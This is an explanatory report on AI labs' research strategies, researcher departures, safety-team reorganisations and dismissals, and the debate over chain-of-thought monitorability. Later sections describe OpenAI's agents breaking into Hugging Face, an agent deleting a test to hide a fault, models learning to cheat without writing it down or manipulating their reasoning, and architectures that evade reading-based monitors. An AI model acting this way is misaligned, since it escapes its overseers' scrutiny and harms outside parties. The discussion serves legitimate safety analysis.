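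Kevin Weil left on the same day. He had been OpenAI's chief product officer until October 2025, when he took over OpenAI for Science, a group of about ten people who built AI tools for scientists. The group had released a model for biology and drug discovery the day before he left. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* that OpenAI then divided the group among other research teams and moved Prism, its research tool, to the team behind the coding product Codex. The company also planned to put Prism and its Atlas browser into a single app.

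A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that OpenAI was moving the science work into the groups that develop its models, products and infrastructure. The Next Web called the change a dismantling. Both descriptions fit, since the work was to continue but without a vice-president whose job was to argue for it. Only about ten people were involved, so the change probably added little labour to the main approach. It is unclear whether it freed much compute.

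### How well concentration has worked

OpenAI's models improved a great deal during these months. OpenAI said that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour, and that the agents' success rate on research tasks had generally risen since January. In June, Chen told Latent Space that the models had become much better at discovering new theorems.

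Mathematics was not one of OpenAI's priorities, so the progress in it probably came from improvements in general ability rather than from a separate mathematics programme. This is some evidence for the main approach, because someone who believes in a few scalable methods would predict it. But Chen also said that reinforcement learning works best in subjects such as mathematics, where an answer is clearly right or wrong, so the models may not have improved as much in other subjects.

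Anthropic's success is some evidence for this view from outside OpenAI. Axios attributed it to a tight focus on coding tools. By April 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, against a little over $25 billion for OpenAI, while it spent about a quarter as much on training, according to The Next Web. Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, considered Anthropic's figures inflated. Even if they are accurate, they mostly support having few products, since a company can sell one kind of product and still fund many kinds of research.

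It is harder to say how much of OpenAI's progress came from concentration. The company's total compute also grew considerably after 2025, so its language models would probably have improved even if it had kept dividing that compute between projects in the same way. Good results on the main approach also do not show what the refused work would have produced. In the worked example, the lab gains 10 whether or not the rival idea would have brought 300. To find out, someone would have to run the refused experiments at full size, and the start-ups that want to do so have far less to spend on compute than OpenAI.

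## The view that labs neglect research outside their main approach

Many of those start-ups belong to people who think the big labs have stopped looking seriously for alternatives. Tworek made the broadest version of this complaint in his Core Memory interview, saying that all the major labs were improving the same transformer technology and selling products that barely differ. According to The Decoder, he thought researchers with unorthodox ideas would struggle to find anywhere to pursue them.

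### Why the labs resemble one another

According to Stellar Moments' *Why One of OpenAI's Top Researchers Walked Away* (2026), an unsigned summary of the interview, Tworek said that 99.9% of users couldn't tell the leading models apart in a blind test. The number is surely rhetorical, and similar products are weak evidence of similar research, since a lab may be testing many things it hasn't released. But he is broadly right that the leading labs share one main approach.

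He gave several reasons for the convergence. Labs have to keep showing strength to hold on to users and justify the cost of their chips, so a project that will probably fail is hard to defend. Organisation charts also limit what researchers can attempt. When OpenAI had about thirty employees, Tworek could move freely between projects. It now has thousands, and each team has a fixed area, so an idea that crosses several areas has no natural owner. A new architecture that also learned in a new way, for example, would concern both the pretraining and the reinforcement learning divisions that Chen described, and each already has a short list of bets.

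Tworek also blamed pay, which he called "pretty crazy these days". Someone who could lose a huge salary after one bad performance review will prefer a project that shows results before the review. This argument is weaker than the others, because a researcher who has already made a fortune can risk failing, or leave, as Tworek did. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had reportedly dropped a holding period on new employees' shares, which might make them a little more willing to take risks.

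Something similar happened at Google DeepMind, which used to give its scientists a good deal of freedom. 虎嗅's *当资本与政治争夺AI，谁有权决定它相信什么？* (2026), a Chinese profile of the DeepMind ethicist Iason Gabriel, describes how ChatGPT's success forced the lab to reconsider language models. Google moved its research division's language-model teams into DeepMind, scientists had much less freedom to do open-ended research, and Hassabis compared the situation to wartime. This account supports Tworek's point about competition and is unrelated to his own dispute.

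Some of the discontent is unrelated to refused requests for compute. Louis Castricato, a computer scientist, began to feel that he was hitting a dead end in his eighth year of studying language models, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

Tworek objects to the transformer on technical grounds because it performs a fixed number of steps for each token, whether the token is a common word like "the" or the answer to a hard sum. He would like a design that uses more steps for harder problems. Reasoning models already achieve some of this effect by writing more tokens for difficult problems, so the main approach partly addresses his objection. A new architecture might do this more efficiently, but someone would have to train one at full size to find out.

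### Tests that no single lab will pay for

Tworek describes the industry's problem in terms from reinforcement learning. A program learning a game has to divide its attempts between exploiting the best moves it knows and exploring moves that may turn out worse. A program that never explores can get stuck with a mediocre strategy. He thinks the industry has almost stopped exploring.

This can happen even if every lab behaves sensibly. As in the earlier numerical example, a lab may refuse a test that would be worth its cost to the field, because rivals would copy much of the gain. There is also a separate argument about shared risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main approach has a 20% chance of stalling before it reaches AGI. If every lab follows it, they all stall together. Now add one serious alternative with a 10% chance of success that doesn't depend on how the main approach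 does:

chance that everyone fails = 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18

The alternative cuts the risk from 20% to 18%. Another lab on the main approach might speed up progress for a while, but the risk would stay at 20% because the same limit would stop that lab too. A reduction of two percentage points is a poor reason for one company to fall behind its competitors this year, but it could be well worth the money for a field that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

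The calculation works for any alternative with a 10% chance of success, but it doesn't help labs choose among the hundreds of ideas researchers have, most of which have far worse odds. It also assumes that the alternative is independent of the main approach. If both depend on transformers, a limitation of transformers could stop both.

Some neglected ideas don't need a frontier lab's compute. Nicky Case and Nora Danger built AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for short, readable programs to explain a set of examples. Their paper, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, reports a score of 13.33% on the public version of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. They compare this with the top three entries in the test's 2025 contest, which scored about the same on a private set of problems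 and cost over 5,000 times as much. Combining AlexNot with the previous year's winning neural network brought the score to 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic programs, and their comparison is with contest entries, not with the labs' best models. Still, two people could test this idea without a lab's resources, while the field-level argument is about ideas that can be tested only at great expense.

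### LeCun's break with Meta

Yann LeCun lost his position at Meta, where he had worked for about twelve years and had been the most senior scientist. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Meta's research lab, FAIR, had pursued long-term work since 2013. While still at Meta, LeCun was telling people that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence.

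Meta was meanwhile building its own language models, the Llama series. Llama 4, released in April 2025, fell short of expectations and lagged behind models from OpenAI and Google. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg responded by pushing for faster deployment of language models and AI products. In June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that labels training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, now reported to Wang.

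The next month, Meta appointed Shengjia Zhao, who had built language models at OpenAI, as a second chief scientist for AI. Meta then cut 600 jobs at Superintelligence Labs. Some of FAIR's senior directors lost their jobs, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In November 2025, LeCun announced that he was leaving to found a company. In a calm post quoted by Fortune (2025), he said he wanted "to continue the Advanced Machine Intelligence research program" that he had pursued with colleagues at FAIR and New York University, and that Meta would be a partner.

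LeCun was much less calm in a later interview with the Financial Times. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* is titled after his remark about working under Wang. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Leaves Meta to Build AMI Labs on ‘World Models’*, a machine-written summary, adds that he called Wang young and inexperienced and linked Llama 4's poor reception to pressure for quick progress. He also said that Meta's published results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Landymore's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit* attributes his departure mainly to his worsening relations with Zuckerberg and Wang.

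Meta's side must be inferred mainly from its decisions. The company had a disappointing flagship model and strong competitors, and Zuckerberg judged that it needed people who could build a better language model quickly. LeCun had said publicly that such models were the wrong goal, so he was an unlikely choice to lead that effort. Tworek, a critic of convergence among labs, thought Meta's strategy might be right for a company that owns the world's largest social network. Stellar Moments reports his view that Meta could use models comparable to everyone else's and make its products different. Meta's willingness to work with LeCun's new company suggests that Zuckerberg didn't consider his research worthless.

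LeCun's scientific disagreement with the industry over language models was real, but it doesn't fully explain when he left, because he had long held that view while keeping his job. In 2025 he also lost direct access to a senior executive and his standing as the company's leading voice on AI, and several of his colleagues left. His remark about being told what to do is a complaint about authority, and he might have made it even about a boss who agreed with him on the science.

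### How a world model learns

A world model is a system that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to its own actions. LeCun wants machines to learn such models mainly from video and other sensory data, much as a baby does. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he described them as "basically mental models of how the world works". He wants systems that use world models to reason and plan, and he advised researchers not to work on language models.

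Prediction is fairly convenient for a language model because its output can represent uncertainty exactly. Given "the cup fell off the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, such as 50% to "table" and 30% to "shelf".

Video is harder because nobody can list the possible next frames. Even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. A model that has to commit to one image will often do best by averaging the possibilities, which produces a blur. LeCun's proposal, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), avoids predicting the image at all. One version works like this:

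1. A neural network called an encoder turns the current frame into a list of numbers, its representation.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes that representation and a possible action, and predicts the representation of the next frame.
3. The encoder turns the real next frame into a representation too.
4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the difference between the two:

error = (predicted representation − actual representation)²

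In a street scene where a car moves at a steady speed and a leaf flutters at random, the car's next position is predictable but the leaf's is not. If the leaf's position is recorded as a single number that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.5. The squared error is then 0.25 whichever value occurs, and training cannot reduce it.

| What the representation keeps | Lowest possible average error | Useful to a driver? |
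|---|---|---|
| Car and leaf | 0.25 | Yes, but the leaf wastes effort |
| Car only | 0 | Yes |
| Nothing | 0 | No |

In the second row, the encoder has dropped an unpredictable detail and kept what matters, which is LeCun's goal. The third row shows the method's best-known failure, called collapse, in which the encoder makes prediction trivially easy by giving every scene the same representation. Researchers prevent this with extra training rules, such as one that requires different scenes to get different representations. Those rules can stop the encoder from discarding everything, but they can't guarantee that it keeps the right things. For example, it may discard a child's ball along with a leaf, because both can be small and move erratically.

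Once the model is trained, a robot can use it to plan. The robot encodes a picture of the goal, tries many sequences of actions in the predictor, and picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. It performs the first action, looks again and repeats. A language-model agent usually plans by writing its next steps as text. LeCun thinks planning with a predictor is better suited to the physical world, where a plan depends on distances, weights and timing that people seldom write down.

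### What AMI Labs has produced

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, has raised $1.03 billion. Its first partner was Nabla, a health technology company that is to get early access to its world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported on papers that LeCun's circle released in late May 2026. The papers included a theoretical result in favour of the JEPA training target but also showed that current models remain brittle. The theoretical result is useful, but it doesn't show that a system trained on that target can run a factory or help a doctor.

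In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, AMI Labs' vice-president of world models, said that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch article. Even some suppliers of world-model companies don't know what those companies are building. Begeek's *World models* (2026) attributes the silence to the companies' wish to keep competitors from copying them. That may be so, but the silence also makes it hard for anyone to tell whether the research is going well. It is unclear how much compute AMI Labs has.

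World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, uses the term "world model" differently. Its Atlas model generates images, three-dimensional scenes and up to a minute of video, so it produces the visual detail that LeCun wants to leave out. It is also a transformer, and World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) says its performance improves with more training compute. A world model could therefore succeed without vindicating LeCun's design, and could even come from the technology he criticises. OpenAI's former Sora researchers are also working on world simulation, so the large labs haven't abandoned the subject.

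### Limits that language models have passed

LeCun's case is strongest if language models are about to run into a wall, and they have passed several of the walls he and others described. In talks from 2023 he argued that a model which writes one token at a time must go wrong in long answers. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with this probability:

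chance of a correct answer = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If the chance of error is one in a thousand at each token, the chance that a 10,000-token answer contains no errors is about 1 in 22,000. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the chance of error is the same at every token and that a model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models do check their work, find mistakes and correct them, and for many problems a longer answer is now more likely to be correct.

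In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If each of the original lines had carried a one-in-a-million risk of an irreparable error, the proof would have had about one chance in 36 million of being right.

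LeCun also maintained that language models cannot reason or plan as people do, according to the Marketing AI Institute. If he meant that they can't carry out long and difficult reasoning, that has proved false. He could reply that the proof checker Lean caught mistakes the model would otherwise have missed, and that a kitchen robot has no equivalent check. That is a fair point about robots, but it is narrower than his original claim.

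Tworek's forecast has done badly so far. Stellar Moments reports that in January 2026 he expected progress to level off soon. By September OpenAI had its automated research intern, and the Riemann proof followed two months later. His separate claim that AGI will require continual learning is still open, because nobody has built AGI.

At a 2025 symposium at MIT, LeCun predicted that within three to five years world models would be the dominant AI architecture and "nobody in their right mind" would use today's kind of language model. That prediction falls due between 2028 and 2030. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he again called language models a dead end in July 2026. A proof about prime numbers is little evidence of whether they can learn to handle the physical world as easily as a toddler does, because that is a separate matter from mathematics.

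### Sutskever and a return to research

Sutskever's position is milder than LeCun's. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese account of his company, summarizes his November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said that adding data, parameters and compute would still improve models but would hardly repeat the leaps of the previous decade, so the field was returning to research.

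Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people do. A model can excel at one task and fail when the setting changes. He favours a learning mechanism closer to the brain's, with its own internal feedback, according to 余 (2026) in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*.

The year after that interview brought at least one leap in mathematics, which counts against his forecast. But reasoning models came from research, so their success also supports his view that new methods matter. His claim about generalisation remains largely untested. A good test would compare how much practice a person and a model need to learn the same unfamiliar skill, and proving new theorems doesn't measure that.

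Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after taking part in the board crisis, and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later. SSI planned to build only a safe superintelligence, without releasing products along the way. Two years later it had published no research. In July 2026 it announced a "substantial" investment from Nvidia that would let it increase its compute tenfold within twelve months. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," the company wrote, as quoted in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). SSI was valued at $32 billion and had no product or revenue.

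Neither Nvidia nor SSI disclosed the size of Nvidia's investment, which several news outlets reported as $5 billion. SSI had already raised $7 billion, according to PitchBook figures cited in 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). Nvidia invested after looking closely at SSI's confidential work. Its decision to invest is better evidence than SSI's own word, but Nvidia also makes the chips SSI will use.

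Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, said in August that the company's first model would come out that month. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) repeated speculation that the model could update its parameters while reading a document. That would be a form of continual learning, and a success for the kind of research Tworek couldn't get OpenAI to fund. Apparently there had been no confirmed release by early December.

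### Silver and learning from experience

David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. He left in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, which intends to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, doesn't report a refused proposal or a quarrel with DeepMind, so Silver's departure is weaker evidence of neglect than Tworek's.

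The large labs use reinforcement learning too, but they apply it to a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text. Silver wants a system to learn mainly by acting, observing the results and repeating whatever earns a reward. One reason is that human text contains only what people already know. Sequoia Capital gives another from Rich Sutton and his colleague Khurram Javed at Oak Lab, who argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, though this figure seems to be only an opinion.

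Tworek disagrees with part of this. According to Stellar Moments, he thinks earlier systems that learned games from scratch never got beyond "lizard brain" reactions because they had no knowledge of the world, which pretraining supplies. The leading critics of the main approach therefore don't agree on a replacement, and a lab that took all of them seriously would have to fund several expensive programmes at once. Silver's approach also needs good rewards, and a business plan or a conversation is much harder to score than a game of Go, which has a winner.

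In April 2026, Ineffable raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in Europe's largest seed round (a company's first major funding). In September it confirmed six senior hires, four of them from DeepMind. Adshead (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that Google Cloud will supply the company's compute, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Ineffable doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

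### How much money the alternatives get

AMI Labs, SSI and Ineffable have together raised about $14 billion since they began, if the reports about Nvidia's investment are right. That is about 2% of the $670 billion that four technology giants planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to 虎嗅. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of the $670 billion will go on serving customers, but the gap is still very large. SSI raised most of the $14 billion, so the other two have far less for a full-size test.

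Some of the money and compute for departed researchers' new companies comes from the companies accused of neglect. Alphabet has invested in SSI, which relied mainly on Google's chips before the Nvidia deal, and Google Cloud supplies Ineffable. Alphabet also backs Jeff Dean's new company. A large company can fund exploratory research this way and share in the gains without taking chips from its own lab's main approach, but the researcher has to leave first.

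## The view that departures are warnings about safety

Safety researchers need chips and staff, just as Tworek and LeCun did. They compete for both with capability research, which aims to make models able to do more, and many people who have left OpenAI think safety work usually loses. If these former employees are right, outsiders should treat such departures as warnings. Safety researchers use new models before the public does and would know if their company had rushed a test or broken a promise. They also tend to be well paid, so they have a strong reason to stay unless something is badly wrong.

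Labs have a commercial reason to favor product work over safety work. A better coding model can bring in revenue within weeks, but when a safety method prevents an accident, nobody hears about it. Labs do want models that follow instructions, because an agent that deletes a customer's files is bad for business, but they have less to gain this year from research on controlling systems that don't exist yet.

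### Anthropic's founders

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. The next year he, his sister Daniela and several former colleagues founded Anthropic. The usual explanation is that they left because of concerns about safety. FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*, an unsigned web summary, calls them exiles "specifically worried about AI dangers".

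OpenAI gave a milder explanation, announcing that the group wanted to do more research and less product development, and that it supported their move. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that the group left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they objected to selling AI. He said he cared more about how a company handled such deals and sales, and found it unproductive to keep arguing against someone else's vision.

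Amodei had helped lead the work on GPT-3 and had more influence over OpenAI's research than almost anyone else. His departure is decent evidence that a senior insider had lost confidence in the company's direction. But because he was not a safety specialist whom other managers had denied chips, it does little to show that safety work was losing the competition for compute. Anthropic later built some of the world's most capable models and came under the same competitive pressure. According to FoxxeLabs, it has dropped a binding commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety controls, and has adopted a nonbinding framework.

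### The Superalignment team

The Superalignment team is much better evidence for the view, because OpenAI had promised it 20% of compute and Fortune reported that the team never came close to getting that much. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, and the company gave them four years from July 2023 to finish the work.

The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it was a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023 and the company expected to have far more later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had 100 chips in the first year and doubled its stock every year after that. Twenty chips running for four years would have given the team this share of the total:

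share = (20 × 4) ÷ (100 + 200 + 400 + 800) = 80 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 5%

The team would have had a fifth of the company's chips in the first year and only 2.5% in the fourth. It lasted only ten months, all of them in the period when the promise required the largest share. OpenAI had published no timetable, so it could in principle have kept its promise by delivering most of the compute in 2026 and 2027, but this defence is weak because the team no longer existed by then.

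The two leaders resigned within hours of each other on 14 May 2024 and gave very different explanations. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*), and that he was leaving for a project that meant a great deal to him personally. Leike at first posted only "I resigned". Three days later he wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

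Leike's explanation deserves more weight because he made a specific complaint about compute, which Fortune's sources later supported. Sutskever's farewell post praised Altman's leadership, but he had written his memo against Altman the year before, so the post was at best a partial statement of his views. He may have had several reasons to leave, including his awkward position after the failed attempt to remove Altman, so it doesn't follow that he privately agreed with Leike about compute.

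Altman conceded to Leike that OpenAI had much more to do on safety, and he and Brockman then defended the company's record in a longer statement. OpenAI then broke up the team and spread its work across other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic that month to continue the same kind of research, which suggests that he objected to how OpenAI treated the work but still thought a frontier lab was a good place to do it.

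At least seven people known for safety work left OpenAI in the six months to mid-May 2024, when its Superalignment team had about 20 members. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at the company, told Fortune (2024) that he couldn't speak for everyone, but suspected that others shared his belief that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for the consequences. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine.

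Two of the seven did not choose to leave. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relayed a report that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, an ally of Sutskever, and Pavel Izmailov for leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner later gave his own account, saying he had written a memo criticising the company's security and refused to sign the staff letter calling for the board to resign. Outsiders never got the evidence needed to choose between the two accounts, a problem that came up again in 2026.

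### Safety teams under a research executive

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes what happened to Superalignment as a familiar cycle in technology companies. Executives favour a team that works on harms, then lose interest as commercial pressure grows, and the team's funding shrinks. Some members speak out, and the company dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Platformer found earlier examples of this cycle at Meta, where Frances Haugen became a whistleblower, and in Google's AI ethics group after Google dismissed Timnit Gebru.

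OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026 looked to some people like the same cycle repeating. Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. Stan noted that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had made its safety organisation report to a research leader. Heidecke, the departing head of safety systems, had joined in 2021 and had held that post since 2024. His work covered training methods for alignment and tests for dangerous abilities in new models. Saachi Jain temporarily replaced him, so the post survived, but its holder now reported to an executive who was also responsible for research.

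The main argument for combining the two comes from Pachocki, who writes in his essay that progress on alignment and monitoring has been "very intertwined with general AI progress". Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, began as alignment research and became essential to making chatbots useful. Reading a model's written reasoning became a way to supervise it only after capability researchers had built reasoning models. On this argument, a safety team inside research can object to a new method while it is still a small experiment, whereas a separate team hears about it late, when the people who built it are already attached to it.

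The arrangement could also help with compute. Leike's team had to ask managers outside the team for more, and those managers kept refusing. An executive in charge of both kinds of work can move chips between them without asking anyone. Glaese also knows the subject. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which she and Pachocki wrote with Guan, Wang and other colleagues, proposes a metric and a set of tests for how well people can supervise a model by reading its reasoning.

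The objection is that she can just as easily move the chips in the other direction. An executive whose research division has spent months on a model has an interest in its passing the safety tests, and will find it hard to judge the results strictly. A merger also makes neglect harder for outsiders to detect. Journalists could establish that OpenAI had broken its promise to Superalignment because the team had a name, a leader and a promised share of compute. If the same people work in a large research division, outsiders can't easily tell how much of its compute goes to safety.

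Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of Heidecke's old job. Research on training well-behaved models probably does benefit from being close to other research. Deciding whether a finished model is safe enough to release is more like an audit, and few people would want an auditor to report to the manager whose accounts are under review. OpenAI has separate oversight bodies, including a Safety Advisory Group and a Safety and Security Committee, so Glaese's division needn't make the final decision. How well the structure works depends a good deal on how often those bodies disagree with the division.

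Heidecke was one of several people to leave safety or ethics posts that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* listed Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist and a former head of mission alignment; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year. But the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer left at about the same time, which makes it hard to see the safety exits as a particular warning about safety. Axios attributed the wider changes mainly to strategy, and one of its sources called them an overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

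### The dismissals of October 2026

The most bitter case began on 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni were researchers. Wang, whom news reports often call a researcher, was a programme manager who helped lead the safety team's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. None of the three was a head of research or could allocate compute. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, while it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

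A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied misconduct. OpenAI replied the next morning. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The two sides' positions, side by side, are these:

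| Point in dispute | The three former employees | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Balesni: they put safety before the company's near-term interests | They broke clear policies on sensitive information |
| Contact with METR | Korbak: OpenAI told him this was the reason, though it was his job | Has not linked the dismissals to METR |
| An executive's email | Wang: she had authorised access and opened a sensitive message by accident | Has not disclosed the particular violations |
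| Effect on remaining staff | They are now afraid to raise concerns | The work requires "a high degree of trust" |
| Outside safety monitors | OpenAI may use the dismissals to limit their access | Has not abandoned its safety commitment |

Wang gives the most detailed explanation. She says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and the two inboxes appeared as one on her screen. She told the executive within minutes of clicking on a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says that he kept his managers informed, that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that board members and top executives knew about the work.

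Korbak says he got his explanation orally, not in writing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety told him at a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, with a number of violations. CBS News quotes the company as saying it reached that conclusion after "a thorough investigation".

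An outsider can't settle this from the statements. OpenAI may be unable to describe the breaches without revealing the information it wanted to protect, but without a description nobody can check its claim. The letter is partly compatible with OpenAI's version. Its authors say that they followed the rules and norms "as they then stood", and that the company was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it. An employee could have shared something for the sake of safety, in a way that seemed normal in August, and still have broken a rule as the company read it in September, in which case the dismissals would be harsh but not a pretext.

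NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three regard the stated reasons as pretexts. In their letter, they say they fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give auditors much less to look at. On 12 September, Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators continuing access to OpenAI, much like an employee's. The claim of pretext becomes more likely if OpenAI quietly narrows that access, and less likely if it keeps the promise in full.

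### Reasoning that people cannot read

The three also took a position on the research question of whether labs should limit the use of architectures that make models harder to monitor. Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing. The main method is to read its written reasoning, called its chain of thought. For instance, an agent that can't fix a faulty program might delete the test that exposes the fault, and may write in its chain of thought that it plans to. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* calls reading the chain of thought far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

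Chain-of-thought monitoring works best if nobody trains the chain of thought to look good. A model that loses points for writing "I will cheat" may learn to cheat without writing it. Pachocki explains in his essay that this was the main reason OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first released reasoning model. If customers could see it, the company would face pressure to make it polite and presentable.

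The dismissed employees and the executives above them had publicly agreed that this method was valuable. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Wang was a co-author, as were Pachocki and Chen. In January 2026 the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, made much the same point in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* and recommended that developers publish standard tests of how monitorable their models are.

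The trouble began on 1 September, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used a looped transformer in part of GPT-6 Astra. In an ordinary transformer, the computation for each token passes once through a stack of layers, and the model then writes a token that people can read. A looped transformer sends it through some of those layers several times before anything comes out. Suppose a model has 100 layers and repeats a block of 20 of them five times:

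layers passed before writing a token = 80 + (20 × 5) = 180

That is 1.8 times the depth of the same model without the loop. If it repeated the block 46 times, it would pass through 1,000 layers before writing a token, while the ordinary model would write ten tokens in the same number of steps. Those ten tokens might not explain much, but a monitor could at least read them. Researchers call the unreadable intermediate results "neuralese".

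Studies cited in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) found that looped models could match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation. Even a 50% reduction would let a lab do twice as much with the same chips. A lab that gives up looping to keep its models readable therefore accepts a serious disadvantage in compute, unless its competitors give it up too.

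Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the method "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the method and take it much further.

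Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", as quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, the loop in the invented example would be acceptable by that measure, but the 46-fold one would not. He blamed "confused reporting" for the risk of a race into unmonitorability. His reply is a good answer to the claim that Astra had abandoned readable reasoning, but a weaker one to the worry about precedent. Kokotajlo told him that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

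Five days after the report, Pachocki published his essay, acknowledging that OpenAI could rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring. He gave three reasons, none of which concerned architecture. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining also lets them solve more problems without writing out any steps. If he is right, a ban on looped transformers would protect monitorability from one threat but not from these three, which would continue to grow.

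In their letter, the dismissed employees quoted Pachocki with approval. They also denied being the source of the leak about Astra, which they said had damaged their own efforts to agree limits between companies. They went further than Pachocki on one point, arguing that no frontier company should go ahead with developments that reduce monitorability as long as labs depend on it for safety. In his essay, Pachocki supports voluntary slowdowns, outside auditors and mandatory safety standards, but he doesn't rule out any kind of architecture. He hopes instead to strengthen monitoring, partly by training monitors that can look directly at a network's internal activity.

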